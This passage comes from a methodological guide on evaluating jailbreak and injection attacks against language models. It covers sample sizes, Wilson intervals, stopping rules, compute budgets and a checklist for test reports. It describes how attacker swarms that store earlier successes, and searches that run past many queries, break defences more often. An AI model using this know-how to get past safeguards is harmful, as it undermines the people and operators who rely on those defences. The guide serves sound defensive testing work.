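A cheap attacker does better if it can learn from earlier cases. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm running on the same model broke 9% of scenarios when it started each one with no record of earlier successes. When it started with an empty store and added each success during the test, it broke 39% with the same limit on tries. The cases are then not independent, because an early lucky find can help with all the later ones. The usual confidence interval may therefore be too narrow, so the tester should repeat the test with the cases in a different order.

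### Fewer cases and earlier stops

Ten cases can be enough to reject a defence. If a search breaks all ten, the Wilson interval for its true success rate is 72% to 100%. On MuSiQue, ten FlashRT searches take about 2.2 hours and cost $6. Approving a defence takes far more cases, because even if all ten searches fail, the true success rate could be as high as 28%. It makes sense to start with ten cases and pay for more only if the defence holds.

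The ten should be a random sample of the application's documents. Wang and colleagues used the first 50 cases of each dataset. That is fine for comparing search programs on the same cases, but those cases may not represent the whole dataset.

Using the time saved to test more cases isn't always worthwhile either. The 10.9 hours that FlashRT needs for 50 MuSiQue cases is enough to run strategy search on about 1,190. If strategy search still succeeded 96% of the time, the interval would narrow to between 95% and 97%. On GovReport, a bigger sample would make the ASR equally precise, but it would still measure how well strategy search works rather than how easily the model breaks.

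Testers can safely stop a search when it succeeds, provided they rerun the text to confirm the result, but stopping because the search seems stuck is riskier. Wang and colleagues stopped TAP after 50 queries without a better score, so they may have missed some late successes. When Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon, 21 of the 34 successes came after the 150th query.

A budget based on average times can also be too small. Searches stop when they succeed but use their whole allowance when they fail, so a robust model takes longer to test than a weak one. A tester who plans for 13 minutes per case may run out of money halfway through testing a good defence. It's safer to set aside enough for several failed searches to use their full allowance.

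Stopping the whole test at the first success causes a different error. Suppose the true success rate is p, the cases are independent, and the tester divides the one success by the number of cases tried. The average reported rate is then

−p ln(p) / (1 − p)

If a tester stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts, the estimated attack success rate (ASR) will be too high on average. With a true rate of 10% and independent attempts, the average estimate is about 26%. A tester who only wants to know whether an attack is possible can stop at the first success, but shouldn't report the result as an ASR.

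### What a test report must state

With the following details, a reader can judge a result and another tester can repeat it.

- Access. State what the attacker could see and use: the weights, output probabilities or only responses, the rest of the context, and the details of any defence. Give the exact version of the model and list any filters that were switched off.
- Goal. Give the user's task, the target output and the scoring rule, with the scorer's error rate and the success rate when there is no attack.
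- Attempts. Give the limit on tries per case, counting restarts and every method used. If strategy search breaks 48 cases and FlashRT breaks one of the two survivors, report 49 of 50 for the two together, and 48 of 50 for strategy search alone.
- Compute. Give GPU-hours, the type and number of GPUs, peak memory for the longest document, and fees for the attacker and target models. Dollar prices need a date.
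- Intervals. Give the number of successes and cases with an interval, and explain how the cases were chosen. For 49 of 50, the Wilson interval is 90% to nearly 100%. If the attacker carried knowledge from one case to the next, say so.
- Failures. List the cases that never broke and explain why each search ended. A search that used all its tries, one that the tester stopped early and one that crashed are all "failures" in a table, but only the search that used all its tries is evidence that the model resisted.
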